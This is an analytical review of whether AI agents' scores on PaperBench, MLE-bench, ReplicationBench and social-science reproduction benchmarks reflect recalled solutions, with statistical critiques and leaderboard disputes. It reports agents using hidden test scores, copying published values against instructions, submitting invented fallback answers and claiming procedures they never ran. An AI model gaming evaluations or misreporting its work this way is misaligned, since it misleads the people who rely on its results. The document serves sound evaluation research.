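An evaluator can enforce the ban more strictly by disconnecting the machine from the internet, as Muthupandiyan and colleagues did in their tests with biological design tools. The evaluator then does not need a complete list of forbidden addresses, but has to supply all the software and data in advance and make sure that none of it contains the solution. Disconnecting the machine does not prevent the model from recalling a solution it has memorised.

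### Whether the models already knew the code

The authors' code is online for almost all of the 20 papers in PaperBench, so a model may have learned it in training. Starace and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say that the code often doesn't cover the whole paper and lacks the `reproduce.sh` script that the benchmark requires. They expected the problem not to affect the 2025 models, because the papers were recent, though it might affect later ones.

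Their argument from recency was reasonable in April 2025. The model versions they tested date from August 2024 to early 2025, and the final versions of the papers came out around June 2024. Companies usually release a model some months after its training cutoff, so most of these final versions probably came too late for the training data. But researchers often post a preprint, and sometimes the code, well before the conference, so some exposure was already possible.

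The argument no longer works for current models. The papers have been public for more than two years, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ReproAgent used to score 73.7%, came out more than a year after the conference. Claiming that such a model had not seen the repositories now requires evidence about its training data.

Gaps in the authors' code are also weaker protection than they seem. Because PaperBench awards partial credit, even half a repository could earn many points. If `reproduce.sh` is missing, an agent that can write a short script can easily replace it. Starace and colleagues also note that the authors' code often contains bugs, but newer models are better at fixing bugs and filling in missing parts, so they can make more use of code they remember imperfectly.

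None of this shows that newer models have memorised the code. Language models memorise text most reliably when it appears many times in the training data, and most research repositories are not widely copied. A model trained on a repository may retain only the general approach, or nothing useful.

OpenAI also keeps a held-out set of papers for internal use. Developers cannot tune their agents to these papers because they do not know which ones were chosen. But the papers and their code are presumably public, so keeping the selection secret does not keep them out of the training data.

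### MLE-bench's rules

MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the competition's description and data and submits a file of predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. The benchmark's main measure is the share of attempts that earn a medal.

Chan and colleagues forbid agents to view solutions online, since many are available on Kaggle and GitHub. They also forbid an agent to write predictions from its own knowledge, so the predictions have to come from a separate model. One competition, for example, asks who wrote various passages of horror fiction. A language model might recognise a passage from a famous story and fill in the author's name, but the rules require the agent to build a classifier.

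Unlike PaperBench's blacklist, this second rule targets recall, but it covers only recalled answers. An agent that recalls the winning solution can still write the same program, train it and submit its predictions without breaking either rule.

Chan and colleagues provide a tool to enforce the rules, in which GPT-4o reads the agent's logs. It looks for predictions the agent wrote by hand, requests to another language model for help, and attempts to access unauthorised resources. A separate check compares the agent's code with public solutions. Because GPT-4o can read what the agent downloaded, it could recognise a winning solution even if nobody had listed its address. It can also misread a log, so its verdicts need checking.

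Chan and colleagues had to give up on evaluating Gemini 1.5 Pro because the API repeatedly blocked the model's outputs as recitation. This may be a sign of recall, though the blocked text could have been common library code or part of a competition's description rather than a winning solution. Still, a ban on viewing solutions online would not have prevented the recitation.

#### Answers in the supplied data

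OpenAI lists four MLE-bench competitions in which the supplied files leak the answers, so an agent can find them without searching the web or remembering anything. In one, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. OpenAI says that this field allows perfect predictions and that the competition should be dropped.

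An agent could train a very simple model on that field and submit the model's predictions. This would follow both rules, because the agent would have viewed no solutions and its predictions would have come from a separate model. OpenAI postponed the fixes to a second version of the benchmark because they would have invalidated results already on the leaderboard.

### Disputes over the leaderboard

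OpenAI can inspect the logs of its own runs, but other teams run their agents on their own machines and submit grading reports, which contain scores, to appear on the MLE-bench leaderboard. OpenAI offers its rule-violation detector as an additional feature, but outsiders can inspect little if a team keeps its logs private. Ding and colleagues found that few research systems publish execution traces, which suggests that this problem will be common.

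In early 2026, *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted results for an agent that improves its solutions over many rounds. Another user read the published code and found that the agent received its score on the hidden test set after each round and used that score to decide which solutions to develop further. MLE-bench's own tool for checking a submission during a run reports only whether the file is valid.

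Test scores leak information about the answers. If the metric is accuracy and each answer is yes or no, an agent can change one prediction and learn the correct answer from whether the score rises or falls. LoongFlow's search was less direct, but it favoured solutions that happened to suit the test set. The user who complained called this data leakage and asked for a separate leaderboard for such entries.

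A maintainer replied that teams did not have to publish their source code or full methodology, and accepted the submission on 20 February. In a version of the leaderboard from around that time, OpenAI marks the two entries with the highest overall scores, LoongFlow and Disarray, for known leakage. OpenAI adds the mark when a team reports its own leakage, so an unmarked entry may be clean or may have leakage that its team did not report. LoongFlow's critics could identify the problem because its developers had published their code.

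Users also complained in 2026 that some agents on the leaderboard searched the web for winning solutions during their runs, and that others came with stored notes recommending models for particular competitions. An agent that opens a winning solution breaks the rule against viewing solutions online. Stored notes are harder to classify because the developers, not the agent, collected them before the run began. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report internet access and any solutions they include in an agent's prompts, but the leaderboard had no column for either.

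By May 2026, the submission form included a question about test scores. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) declares that the agent received no signals from the hidden test set. The declaration doesn't mention web searches or stored solutions. According to warlockee, OpenAI had by then paused new submissions, as stated in a note dated 24 April.

#### The AI4Code result

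One disputed result shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent fetched a solution or recalled it. In the AI4Code competition, the code cells of a notebook are given in order, and the task is to work out where each piece of explanatory text belongs. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted scores of 0.855 to 0.861 on behalf of the company Dalpha for its agent. A medal required 0.853, and a commenter who checked the other agents' entries found none above 0.836.

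Dalpha later published some of the code its agent had written. The commenter compared it with the original competition's winning solution, which had been public since November 2022, and listed six design choices they shared. For example, both process the whole notebook as one sequence and predict each cell's relative position. The second-place solution had a quite different design.

The similarity has several possible explanations:

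- The agent found the winning solution online. BenMyoung says that it did not use web search, although its machine was connected to the internet and downloaded a pretrained model during the run.
- The developers put the design into the agent's prompts or stored notes. The commenter asked about this.
- The underlying Gemini models remembered the winning solution from training. The commenter considered this plausible and said that the comparison was not meant to suggest anything improper.
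- The agent arrived at the design by experiment. BenMyoung describes quick trials on small samples of the data, which the agent used to choose an approach before training at full scale.

The six shared choices would be stronger evidence if each were arbitrary, but some follow from the data. The order of the code cells is already known, so it makes sense to keep it fixed. Some notebooks are variants of the same original, and a careful engineer would put all of those variants in either the training data or the validation data. Predicting relative position from a single long sequence is more distinctive, but other people could arrive at it independently.

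The commenter asked for the agent's transcripts and asked whether anyone had run the plagiarism check. BenMyoung next commented in late April, saying that the team would update its submission once OpenAI had published new criteria, but did not address either request.

An evaluator could check complete logs to see whether the agent downloaded the solution, and complete prompts to see whether the developers supplied it. If neither happened, the agent obeyed the ban, but its model could still have recalled the winning design. MLE-bench's rules would allow that, because the predictions came from a model the agent had trained. To judge how likely recall is, the evaluator has to find out how much the agent's model could recall about the competition before the run.

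## MLE-bench: does a model score higher on competitions it knows?

If recall inflates an agent's scores, the agent should do better on tasks its model already knows. Chan and colleagues tested for this when OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024. They measured how well GPT-4o's base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant, could predict public text about each competition, and compared this with the agent's results. They also rewrote the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise. Neither experiment showed an effect, but both could have missed a fairly large one.

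### The benchmark and its scores

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, which were less carefully vetted, and went through the remaining 586 by hand to find 75 suitable ones. They left out datasets widely used outside Kaggle, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, partly because a model is more likely to have memorised them.

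Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition ends, so for most competitions OpenAI built a new test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it. The benchmark compares the agent's score on this set with the original human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or in the top 40% in one with fewer than 100.

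OpenAI gave each agent 24 hours and one A10 GPU per attempt. The best results in 2024 came from AIDE, a program that repeatedly asks a language model for a solution, runs it and asks for improvements. The table shows the percentage of attempts that earned a medal, by difficulty. A competition is low difficulty if an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time, and high difficulty if they would need more than ten hours.

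| Agent | Model | Date | Low (22) | Medium (38) | High (15) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | October 2024 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |

In early 2026, MLEvolve tied for the highest overall score among the leaderboard entries that OpenAI had not flagged for known leakage. It ran for 12 hours per competition, half the time AIDE had.

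Agents no longer need elaborate software around the model to score this well. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested an agent called Malena, a single long session in which the model reads files and runs commands until time runs out. With GLM 5.2, a model that researchers can run on their own machines, Malena earned medals in 55.7% of attempts on 14 MLE-bench competitions. It also matched or beat four more complex systems, including MLEvolve, when all used the same frontier model and hardware.

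### Past competitions as a stand-in for papers

An agent working on a past Kaggle competition, like one replicating a paper, has to write and run machine learning code for a problem that people have already solved in public. After a competition, the winners often post explanations of their solutions, and other participants publish their notebooks. These texts can get into a model's training data just as papers and repositories can.

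An agent that replicates a paper is given the method, while an MLE-bench agent is given only the problem and the data. Recall can therefore contribute more on MLE-bench, because the agent may remember a winning method it wasn't given. Remembering a leaderboard score doesn't help, because there is no published number to reproduce and the grader computes the score from the agent's predictions. MLE-bench therefore mainly tests for recall of methods and code, which rerunning an agent's code fails to catch.

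### Measuring familiarity

Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training, as Carlini and others had found in earlier work. Chan and colleagues use this to define a model's familiarity with a document. If the document $d$ consists of $n$ tokens (words or fragments of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its familiarity is the average probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

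$$F(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

For each competition, MLE-bench averages this measure over the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' accounts of their solutions.

If a document has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its familiarity is their arithmetic mean, 0.50. Their geometric mean, $\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}$, is 0.36. Researchers more often use the geometric mean, usually as its inverse, perplexity.

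The choice matters because the tokens that show whether a model has read a post are often unlikely, while common words, which any model can predict, dominate the arithmetic mean. If the third token is an unusual learning rate, a model that had never read the post might give it a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The arithmetic mean would drop only from 0.50 to 0.47, but the geometric mean would drop from 0.36 to 0.08.

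OpenAI's calculation loses a little more of this information. It samples up to 1,000 positions in each document and looks up the model's ten most probable tokens at each one. If the actual token is not among them, its probability counts as zero. A geometric mean would therefore not work, because a single zero would make it zero.

Competitions use different metrics, so Chan and colleagues put the agent's scores on a common scale before comparing them with familiarity. Each competition comes with a sample submission, a file of placeholder predictions in the right format. If it scores $s_{\text{sample}}$ and the threshold for a gold medal is $s_{\text{gold}}$, an agent with score $s$ gets

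$$\frac{s - s_{\text{sample}}}{s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{sample}}}.$$

An agent that does no better than the sample submission gets 0, and one that just reaches gold gets 1. For example, if the sample submission has an error of 2.0, gold requires 0.5 and the agent achieves 0.8, the agent's normalised score is $(2.0 - 0.8)/(2.0 - 0.5) = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8$.

Chan and colleagues plotted GPT-4o's normalised scores against its base model's familiarity with each competition and found no positive relationship.

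### What the plot could have missed

Seventy-five competitions are too few to detect a weak relationship. At the usual 5% significance level, a sample of $n$ competitions gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ if

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \approx \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{n - 3}} = \frac{2.80}{\sqrt{72}} = 0.33,$$

which corresponds to $r \approx 0.32$. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly 10% of the variation in scores between competitions and still have a substantial chance of going unnoticed.

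The real effect of exposure could be stronger than that, because familiarity is an imperfect measure of whether the model trained on a text. Suppose true exposure correlates at 0.5 with the agent's scores, and measured familiarity correlates at 0.5 with true exposure. If familiarity is related to the scores only through exposure, the plot would show a correlation of about 0.25, which a test on 75 competitions would fail to detect about four times in ten.

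Familiarity is probably a rough measure, because a model can predict generic prose that it has never seen. For example, one 2019 competition asks for predictions of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. Its page lists deadlines for entering, merging teams and submitting, in boilerplate that a model could have learned from any other Kaggle page. Standard text like this makes a competition look familiar. A model may also have learned the main idea of a winner's post that looks unfamiliar because its style is unusual. An evaluator could correct for some of this by subtracting the familiarity of a second model that finished training before the competition.

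Chan and colleagues also measured familiarity in the base model, but the agent used the finished GPT-4o. The later training may have changed what the model can recall. Even if it didn't, predicting a winner's post word by word is different from producing the winner's method while writing a program.

The normalised scores are also noisy, because GPT-4o with AIDE produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts and an attempt without a score counts as zero. Much of the variation between competitions may therefore reflect crashes and formatting errors, which have little to do with whether the model knows the winning approach.

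The scale also makes small gains hard to see at the top, where a winner's tricks matter most. In the AI4Code competition from the previous section, the agents other than Dalpha's fell at least 0.017 short of a medal. Closing that gap would earn a medal but probably change the normalised score by only a few hundredths.

#### Fame, age and difficulty

People discuss famous competitions more, so a model is more likely to know them. These competitions also attract more teams, which makes gold harder to reach. In a competition with 3,000 teams, gold goes to the top 16, or about 0.5%, whereas in one with 50 teams it goes to the top 10%. If models know the hard competitions best, the difficulty lowers their scores there and may cancel out a real benefit from recall.

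Age has the opposite effect. Text about an old competition has had longer to spread across the web, and an agent with modern pretrained models can often beat the methods people used at the time. Older competitions could therefore combine high familiarity with high scores even if the agent recalled nothing about them. An evaluator who doesn't adjust for both factors can't interpret a flat or rising plot with much confidence.

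One way to remove most of this confounding is to compare two models, $A$ and $B$, on the same competitions. For each competition $c$, with $S$ for the normalised score, the evaluator fits

$$S_A(c) - S_B(c) = a + b\,\big[F_A(c) - F_B(c)\big] + \varepsilon_c.$$

Competition difficulty affects both models, so it largely cancels in the difference between their scores. The constant $a$ captures any general advantage of one model over the other, and $\varepsilon_c$ is noise. A positive $b$ would mean that a model does better, relative to the other, on competitions that are unusually familiar to it. This would be better evidence of recall than a correlation in a single model. The familiarity scores would be comparable only if both models split text into tokens in the same way.

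### Rewriting the descriptions

An evaluator can avoid confounding by testing GPT-4o on the same competitions with and without their identities hidden. If GPT-4o recognises a competition and recalls a solution, hiding the competition's identity should lower its score.

Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle, and any text that was not strictly necessary. Over ten runs on the rewritten versions, GPT-4o with AIDE earned medals in 8.4 ± 1.0% of attempts, compared with 8.5 ± 0.6% with the original descriptions.

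If the ± values are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.17 \text{ points}.$$

The estimated loss from rewriting is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +2.4. At the upper end, GPT-4o would have lost more than a quarter of its original score. With this much noise, the loss would have to be at least about 3.3 points, nearly 40% of the original score, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

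More runs would have taken a lot of compute. A standard error of 1.0 over ten runs implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 3.2 points in the benchmark score. OpenAI would therefore have needed about 160 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss. At 1,800 GPU-hours per run, that is nearly 300,000 GPU-hours per version.

The same experiment would be far more informative with a current agent, because its higher score could fall further. MLEvolve scores 61.3%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If its scores on rewritten descriptions varied as much, the comparison could detect a loss of about 5 points, which is less than a tenth of its score.

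#### Whether the rewriting hid anything

The paper prints both versions of the description for the competition on atoms. The rewritten version removes the names of the host universities, the prizes, the deadlines and a citation. But the agent still has to predict a column named `scalar_coupling_constant`, and its files still include `mulliken_charges.csv` and `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv`. Anyone who had worked on the competition would recognise it immediately, and a model trained on text about it might too.

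The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o does not depend on a competition's name or original wording. It provides little evidence about whether the data triggers recall. An evaluator could check how well the rewriting worked by giving the model the new description and asking it to name the competition.

Renaming the files and columns would hide the competition more thoroughly, but it would also remove information that a competent chemist would use. If `mulliken_charges.csv` became `file_3.csv`, a lower score could mean either that the agent had lost its cue for recalling the winning solution or that it no longer knew what the numbers were. Chan and colleagues' lighter rewriting largely avoids this ambiguity, but the cues it leaves in place make a null result less informative.

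### Remembered data

The Titanic data that GPT-4's base model could continue from memory come from a Kaggle competition to predict which passengers survived. The training file includes a column with that answer, so a model that has memorised rows from the file has also memorised the answers for those passengers.

The Titanic competition is an extreme case because it is a standard exercise for beginners and its data appear in many tutorials. It is also not one of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. The observation shows that a language model can store rows of a Kaggle dataset, but not that any model has stored rows of less popular datasets.

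Most of MLE-bench's test answers come from training files that Kaggle published, so a model could have seen them. The familiarity analysis would not reveal whether it had, because the analysis covers the competition page and discussion posts but not the data. The main protection is the benchmark's ban on writing predictions from memory.

Submitting predictions to Kaggle itself avoids the problem if Kaggle has never released the test answers. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, did this with several agents on low-difficulty competitions that still accepted late entries. Every agent won fewer medals on the real leaderboard than on MLE-bench's version. For example, the medal rate of AIDE with o1-preview dropped from 20% to 7%.

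Memorised test answers could cause such a gap, but there are simpler explanations. Kulibaba and colleagues attribute the gap to how MLE-bench builds its test sets, which may be easier than the real ones. The sample is also small. The percentages fit a set of 15 competitions, so AIDE won three medals on one leaderboard and one on the other, and each system ran only once. AIDE's medals on the two leaderboards were for different competitions, which suggests luck played a large part.

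### Newer models

Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect on their results but gave no guarantee that this would hold for future models. They suggested adding new competitions regularly. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, they again reported that they had not been able to show an effect of contamination, but called it "still a worry".

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some recent base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When they gave no credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This doesn't prove that MLE-bench scores are inflated, because reciting an answer is easier than rebuilding a winning program, but it gives more reason not to assume that a recent model hasn't memorised public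 test material.

A measure of familiarity with discussion posts would also miss a newer source of exposure. Brilliantov and colleagues describe a growing line of work in which developers train models directly on machine learning engineering tasks, including by reinforcement learning. A model could learn from this training which methods win on Kaggle without getting better at predicting the winners' posts.

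Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the familiarity analysis or the rewriting experiment on a 2025 or 2026 model. Later teams have mostly mentioned exposure as a caveat or tried other ways to limit it. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023 and adds two recent competitions to its tests. *AgentGA* (2026) recommends interpreting scores on public Kaggle competitions as performance with whatever prior knowledge the model has. It also notes that agents built on the same model have the same potential exposure, which makes comparisons between them fairer but doesn't correct their absolute scores.

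*MLE-STAR* (2025) compares its agent's final programs with top discussion posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the program sufficiently novel in all 75 comparisons. However, these covered only seven competitions, and an agent that refines a remembered idea for hours may end up with a program that no longer resembles the post.

#### Evidence from single replies

Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence about 2026 models. In one condition, the model received the task description and an overview of the data and had to write a complete program in a single reply, which it could revise only if the program crashed. In the other, the model could explore the data and run code before submitting. Both conditions had a six-hour limit. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest models in this comparison, did far better when they could explore.

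The experiment is much stronger evidence against memorised code than against memorised ideas. If these models could simply recite winning programs, a single reply should have been enough. It wasn't, so recitation can't explain most of their success. But a model that remembered only the winning strategy would also benefit from exploring, because it would still have to fit the strategy to the files and fix its mistakes.

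The competition on atoms is also among the ten that Brilliantov and colleagues found hardest for agents, although it ended in August 2019 and its solutions have had years to circulate. OpenAI lists a fault in this task: one of the supplied files lacks the molecules in the test set. The agents may have struggled for that reason, so their results are weak evidence that public solutions don't help much.

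#### Recent competitions

Models score lower on newer competitions, as one would expect if recall helps with the older ones. Chan and colleagues found that their 2024 models won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Kulibaba and colleagues tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, and none won a medal. Their own agent beat 14% of human participants on these competitions and 47.6% on older ones.

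Difficulty could explain both results. Chan and colleagues say that their more recent competitions were often harder. Kulibaba and colleagues chose recent competitions mainly to compare agents fairly with people, since the participants, unlike those in 2015, had almost the same tools as the agents. Those competitions also had large prizes and strong participation.

Another of Kulibaba and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on recall. Their agent can normally look up ideas in Kaggle notebooks and research papers, except for anything about solutions to the competition at hand, and the experiment removes this access. If the agent's model already remembered good ideas for the old competitions, the removal should hurt mainly on the new ones. The loss was about the same on both, at 2.5 percentage points on the old competitions and 2.4 on the new. The relative loss, which Kulibaba and colleagues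 emphasise, was larger on the new competitions because the starting score there was lower.

#### Access to token probabilities

Repeating the familiarity analysis requires the probability that a model gives to each token of an existing text. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so outsiders can't redo the original calculation. Commercial chat services are a poor substitute because, if they return probabilities at all, these are typically for the tokens of the model's own reply, not for a document the user supplies.

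Models with public weights don't have this restriction. A researcher can run a discussion post through the model once and get the probability of every token, including those outside the top ten. Brilliantov and colleagues ran all their models on their own servers, so they could have calculated this for the same models whose medal rates they measured. Scores for a larger sample may already exist, since *Praxist* (2026) reports a run of DeepSeek V4 Pro on all 75 competitions.

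## Asking for the result without allowing an experiment

One way to test whether a model knows the answer to a task is to take away the agent's means of running an experiment and ask for the result anyway. A correct reply must have come from memory, the supplied text, mental arithmetic or a good guess. This test is more direct than a familiarity score, which can be high even if the model doesn't know the answer.

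### The no-computation baseline

*ReplicationBench*, released in October 2025, uses this method in astrophysics. Its 111 tasks come from 20 papers, and most of the tasks were written by an author of the source paper. The agent receives the paper's text and data, and has up to six hours to compute the numbers each task requires. A program gives credit for a task only if every number matches the published value within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

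For the no-computation baseline, the team removed the tools for running code and made each model submit its best guess for every task. They sampled each paper ten times, both with and without letting the model reason at length first ("thinking"). The table gives scores in percent. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which agents had all their tools and the paper still contained the published values.

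| Model | Normal score | No code, without thinking | No code, with thinking | Values left in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 23 |

All the guess rates are under 9%, and the team concludes that leakage is not a concern. But the scores with all tools available are low too. o4-mini's guess rate was more than half its score with tools, while GPT-5's was about a seventh.

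Some of the correct guesses may not be memories. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria, and nobody would reach the answer, 864,268, by reasoning alone. But another is to give the typical force error of a simulation program, which is 0.000011. A physicist might guess the right order of magnitude, which would earn credit if the tolerance were loose enough. A model could also use the numbers left in the paper's text to narrow down an answer. GPT-5's low rate is another reason not to treat these columns as pure recall, since it was probably trained on at least as much astrophysics as o4-mini, an older and smaller model.

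### Hiding the published values

The baseline only works if the supplied paper doesn't contain the answers. The team therefore removed the figures and had a language model copy each paper in paragraph-sized pieces, replacing the values requested in the tasks with a mask. They then used a second prompt to have a model search the masked text for anything that still gave an answer away. This cost less than $5 per paper.

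When the team left the values in, some agents copied them, although the prompt told them not to. They often did this after several failed attempts at the calculation. The paper's text reports gains of 15 to 20 points or more for certain agents, but its tables show only one gain that large, 27 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained 7 to 9 points. The other three models scored 2 or 3 points lower, which could be noise, since the team ran this experiment only once.

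Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had the same problem with 48 social science papers. In early versions of their system, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, the agent never receives the paper. It gets a description of the methods without any results, the original data, and the paper's tables with every value blanked out.

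In the experiment with unmasked papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used an answer it could see, so it might well use one it remembered. GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models gained nothing from seeing the answers, so for them a forced guess probably overstates how much recalled numbers contribute to the normal score. A remembered value could still influence when they stop debugging.

#### Fallback answers and monitors

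The team added the no-computation baseline because experts reading early runs had found invented answers. When an agent's calculation failed, it would sometimes submit a "best-guess fallback" instead of leaving the field empty. Some agents also attributed results to procedures they had not carried out, such as visual inspection.

According to *ReplicationBench*, language models prompted to act as monitors "can easily catch most instances of cheating", particularly guessing. The paper gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The team also reports seeing no evidence of guessing in the final runs, after it improved the prompts and the masking. If that is right, the normal scores contain few outright guesses, and subtracting the guess rate from them gives a worst-case estimate.

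### Adjusting a score for guessing

For example, if an agent scores $S = 20\%$ with all its tools and the same model correctly guesses $g = 9\%$ of the answers without them, up to 9 points of the score could be recall. The adjustment subtracts those points, leaving at least 11 that the agent must have earned by solving tasks.

The 11 points are a minimum because the agent may also be able to solve some of the tasks it can guess. Suppose it solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and guessing correctly is independent of solving. Its score is then the share it solves plus the correct guesses among the rest:

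$$S = p + (1 - p)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{S - g}{1 - g} = \frac{0.20 - 0.09}{1 - 0.09} \approx 0.12.$$

Solving alone would account for about 12%. If the agent could solve every task it could guess, the figure would be the full 20%.

The same calculation changes how some of the real models compare. GPT-5 and o3 have similar normal scores, 18% and 16%, but adjusting them with the higher guess rate for each model lowers them to about 16% and 8%.

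Independence is a strong assumption. Agents do better on easier tasks, and if the answers to those tasks are also easier to guess, the adjustment removes too much. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by estimating $S$ and $g$ separately for each task over many runs and averaging the adjusted values.

Guessing matters far more for the direction of an effect. When the agents that Kohler and colleagues tested produced a coefficient, they got its sign right 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the agent. Always answering "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With $g = 0.68$, the adjusted figures are 22% for the weakest agent and 72% for the strongest, so the gap between them grows from 16 points to 50.

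### Recall that the baseline misses

*ReplicationBench* warns that its guess rate is not a strict upper bound on contamination, but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that in the baseline, the model has to give answers without running anything. A model that remembers the authors' code or how they filtered their data can't use that memory there, but it can use it to compute the right number once it has its tools back.

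A model may also recall a result only partway through the work. Suppose an agent gets 71.8 with one data filter and 73.4 with another, and the published value is 73.4. The model could not have produced that number if asked at the outset, but it may recognise the number when it sees both results, and keep the second filter. Recognising a number is usually easier than producing it. An evaluator could test for this by showing the model the published value alongside three plausible alternatives. If the model picks the published value much more than 25% of the time, that would suggest recognition, provided that nothing else distinguishes it from the alternatives.

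The guess rate is not a lower bound on recall either, because it includes lucky and well-informed guesses.

### Asking the agent to name the paper

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognised the studies they were working on. Their benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Because the benchmark tests reproduction, agents receive each paper's original code and data, with identifying details removed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%.

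In a separate test, the agents had to work out each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymised files. Claude Code got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex did so for none. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely identify the papers and therefore probably analyse the files rather than recall the studies.

Requiring all four fields to be correct makes recognition look rarer than it was, because a model can identify a paper and still get its year wrong. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5% of the papers, which is hard to do by guessing. A correct year or journal is weak evidence, because the files may contain clues to the date and many of the papers came from a few families of journals.

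Codex's zero is even harder to interpret. Codex answered "unknown" for the authors, journal and year of 92.6% of the papers, whereas Claude Code usually attempted an answer. The difference could reflect each agent's willingness to guess as much as its memory of the papers.

#### Does failing to name a paper rule out recall?

Naming a paper from its code is a different ability from using memorised code, since a model can continue a familiar program without knowing where it came from. The probe also gives the model code and asks for the paper, whereas an ordinary replication task gives the agent the title, which it might use to recall the results.

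In another experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, removing papers' titles and authors did lower the agents' scores. On the social science tasks in CORE-Bench, which also tests reproduction, both agents scored 100% with this information. Without it, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The team takes this as a sign that agents can retrieve or infer answers from identifying details.

Recall is only one possible explanation, because a title also tells an agent what the study is about, which helps it choose the right output. Most of Codex's loss came from tasks it could no longer complete, whose share rose from zero to 16.7%. This looks more like trouble running the code than failure to remember an answer. Claude Code still completed nearly every task but got more answers wrong, which fits recall better, though the loss of context could also explain it.

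An agent's failure to identify a paper is therefore weak evidence that it isn't recalling the paper's results. A better test would compare an agent's accuracy on papers it could name with its accuracy on papers it couldn't, after adjusting for difficulty. With only six or ten recognised papers and an agent that already gets 93.4% of tasks right, the comparison would have little chance of finding a difference.

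The high scores on this benchmark have a simpler explanation than recall. The agents had the authors' code, and apart from ten impossible tasks, the benchmark includes only results that the code reproduces consistently. An agent that can get the code to run doesn't need to remember the published results.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Those ten tasks lack data or code, and the correct answer is to report this. They work like a no-computation baseline in which the agent is allowed to decline. Neither agent invented a result for any of them when it had only the anonymised files. That is encouraging, but an agent that invents results about 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of inventing none in ten tasks. Removing the papers' names may also have removed the cue for recalling a number.

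When Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the original paper as well, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible. Similarly, agents in astrophysics often copied the published value after their own attempts had failed.

### Asking for the effect size

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, asked directly for the published result. Their agent receives a claim from a published study, the data and the paper, and writes its own code to test the claim. They compared the agent's estimate with the published one using Cohen's $d$, a standardised effect size that for two groups is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation. With Claude Opus 4.7, the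 estimate was within 0.05 of the published $d$ in 24% of the 169 studies that gave a usable estimate.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model only the paper's reference and the claim. They would count a study as suspect if the recalled effect was within 0.05 of the published one. The model labelled 14 of the 180 papers in the full set as known, but none of its recalled effects was within even 0.20 of the published value.

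The memorisation test gave no reason to suspect any study, so there were none to exclude or analyse separately, and the 24% figure did not change. Holtdirk and colleagues describe their results as "largely robust", but the table they cite for this contains only the results of that test.

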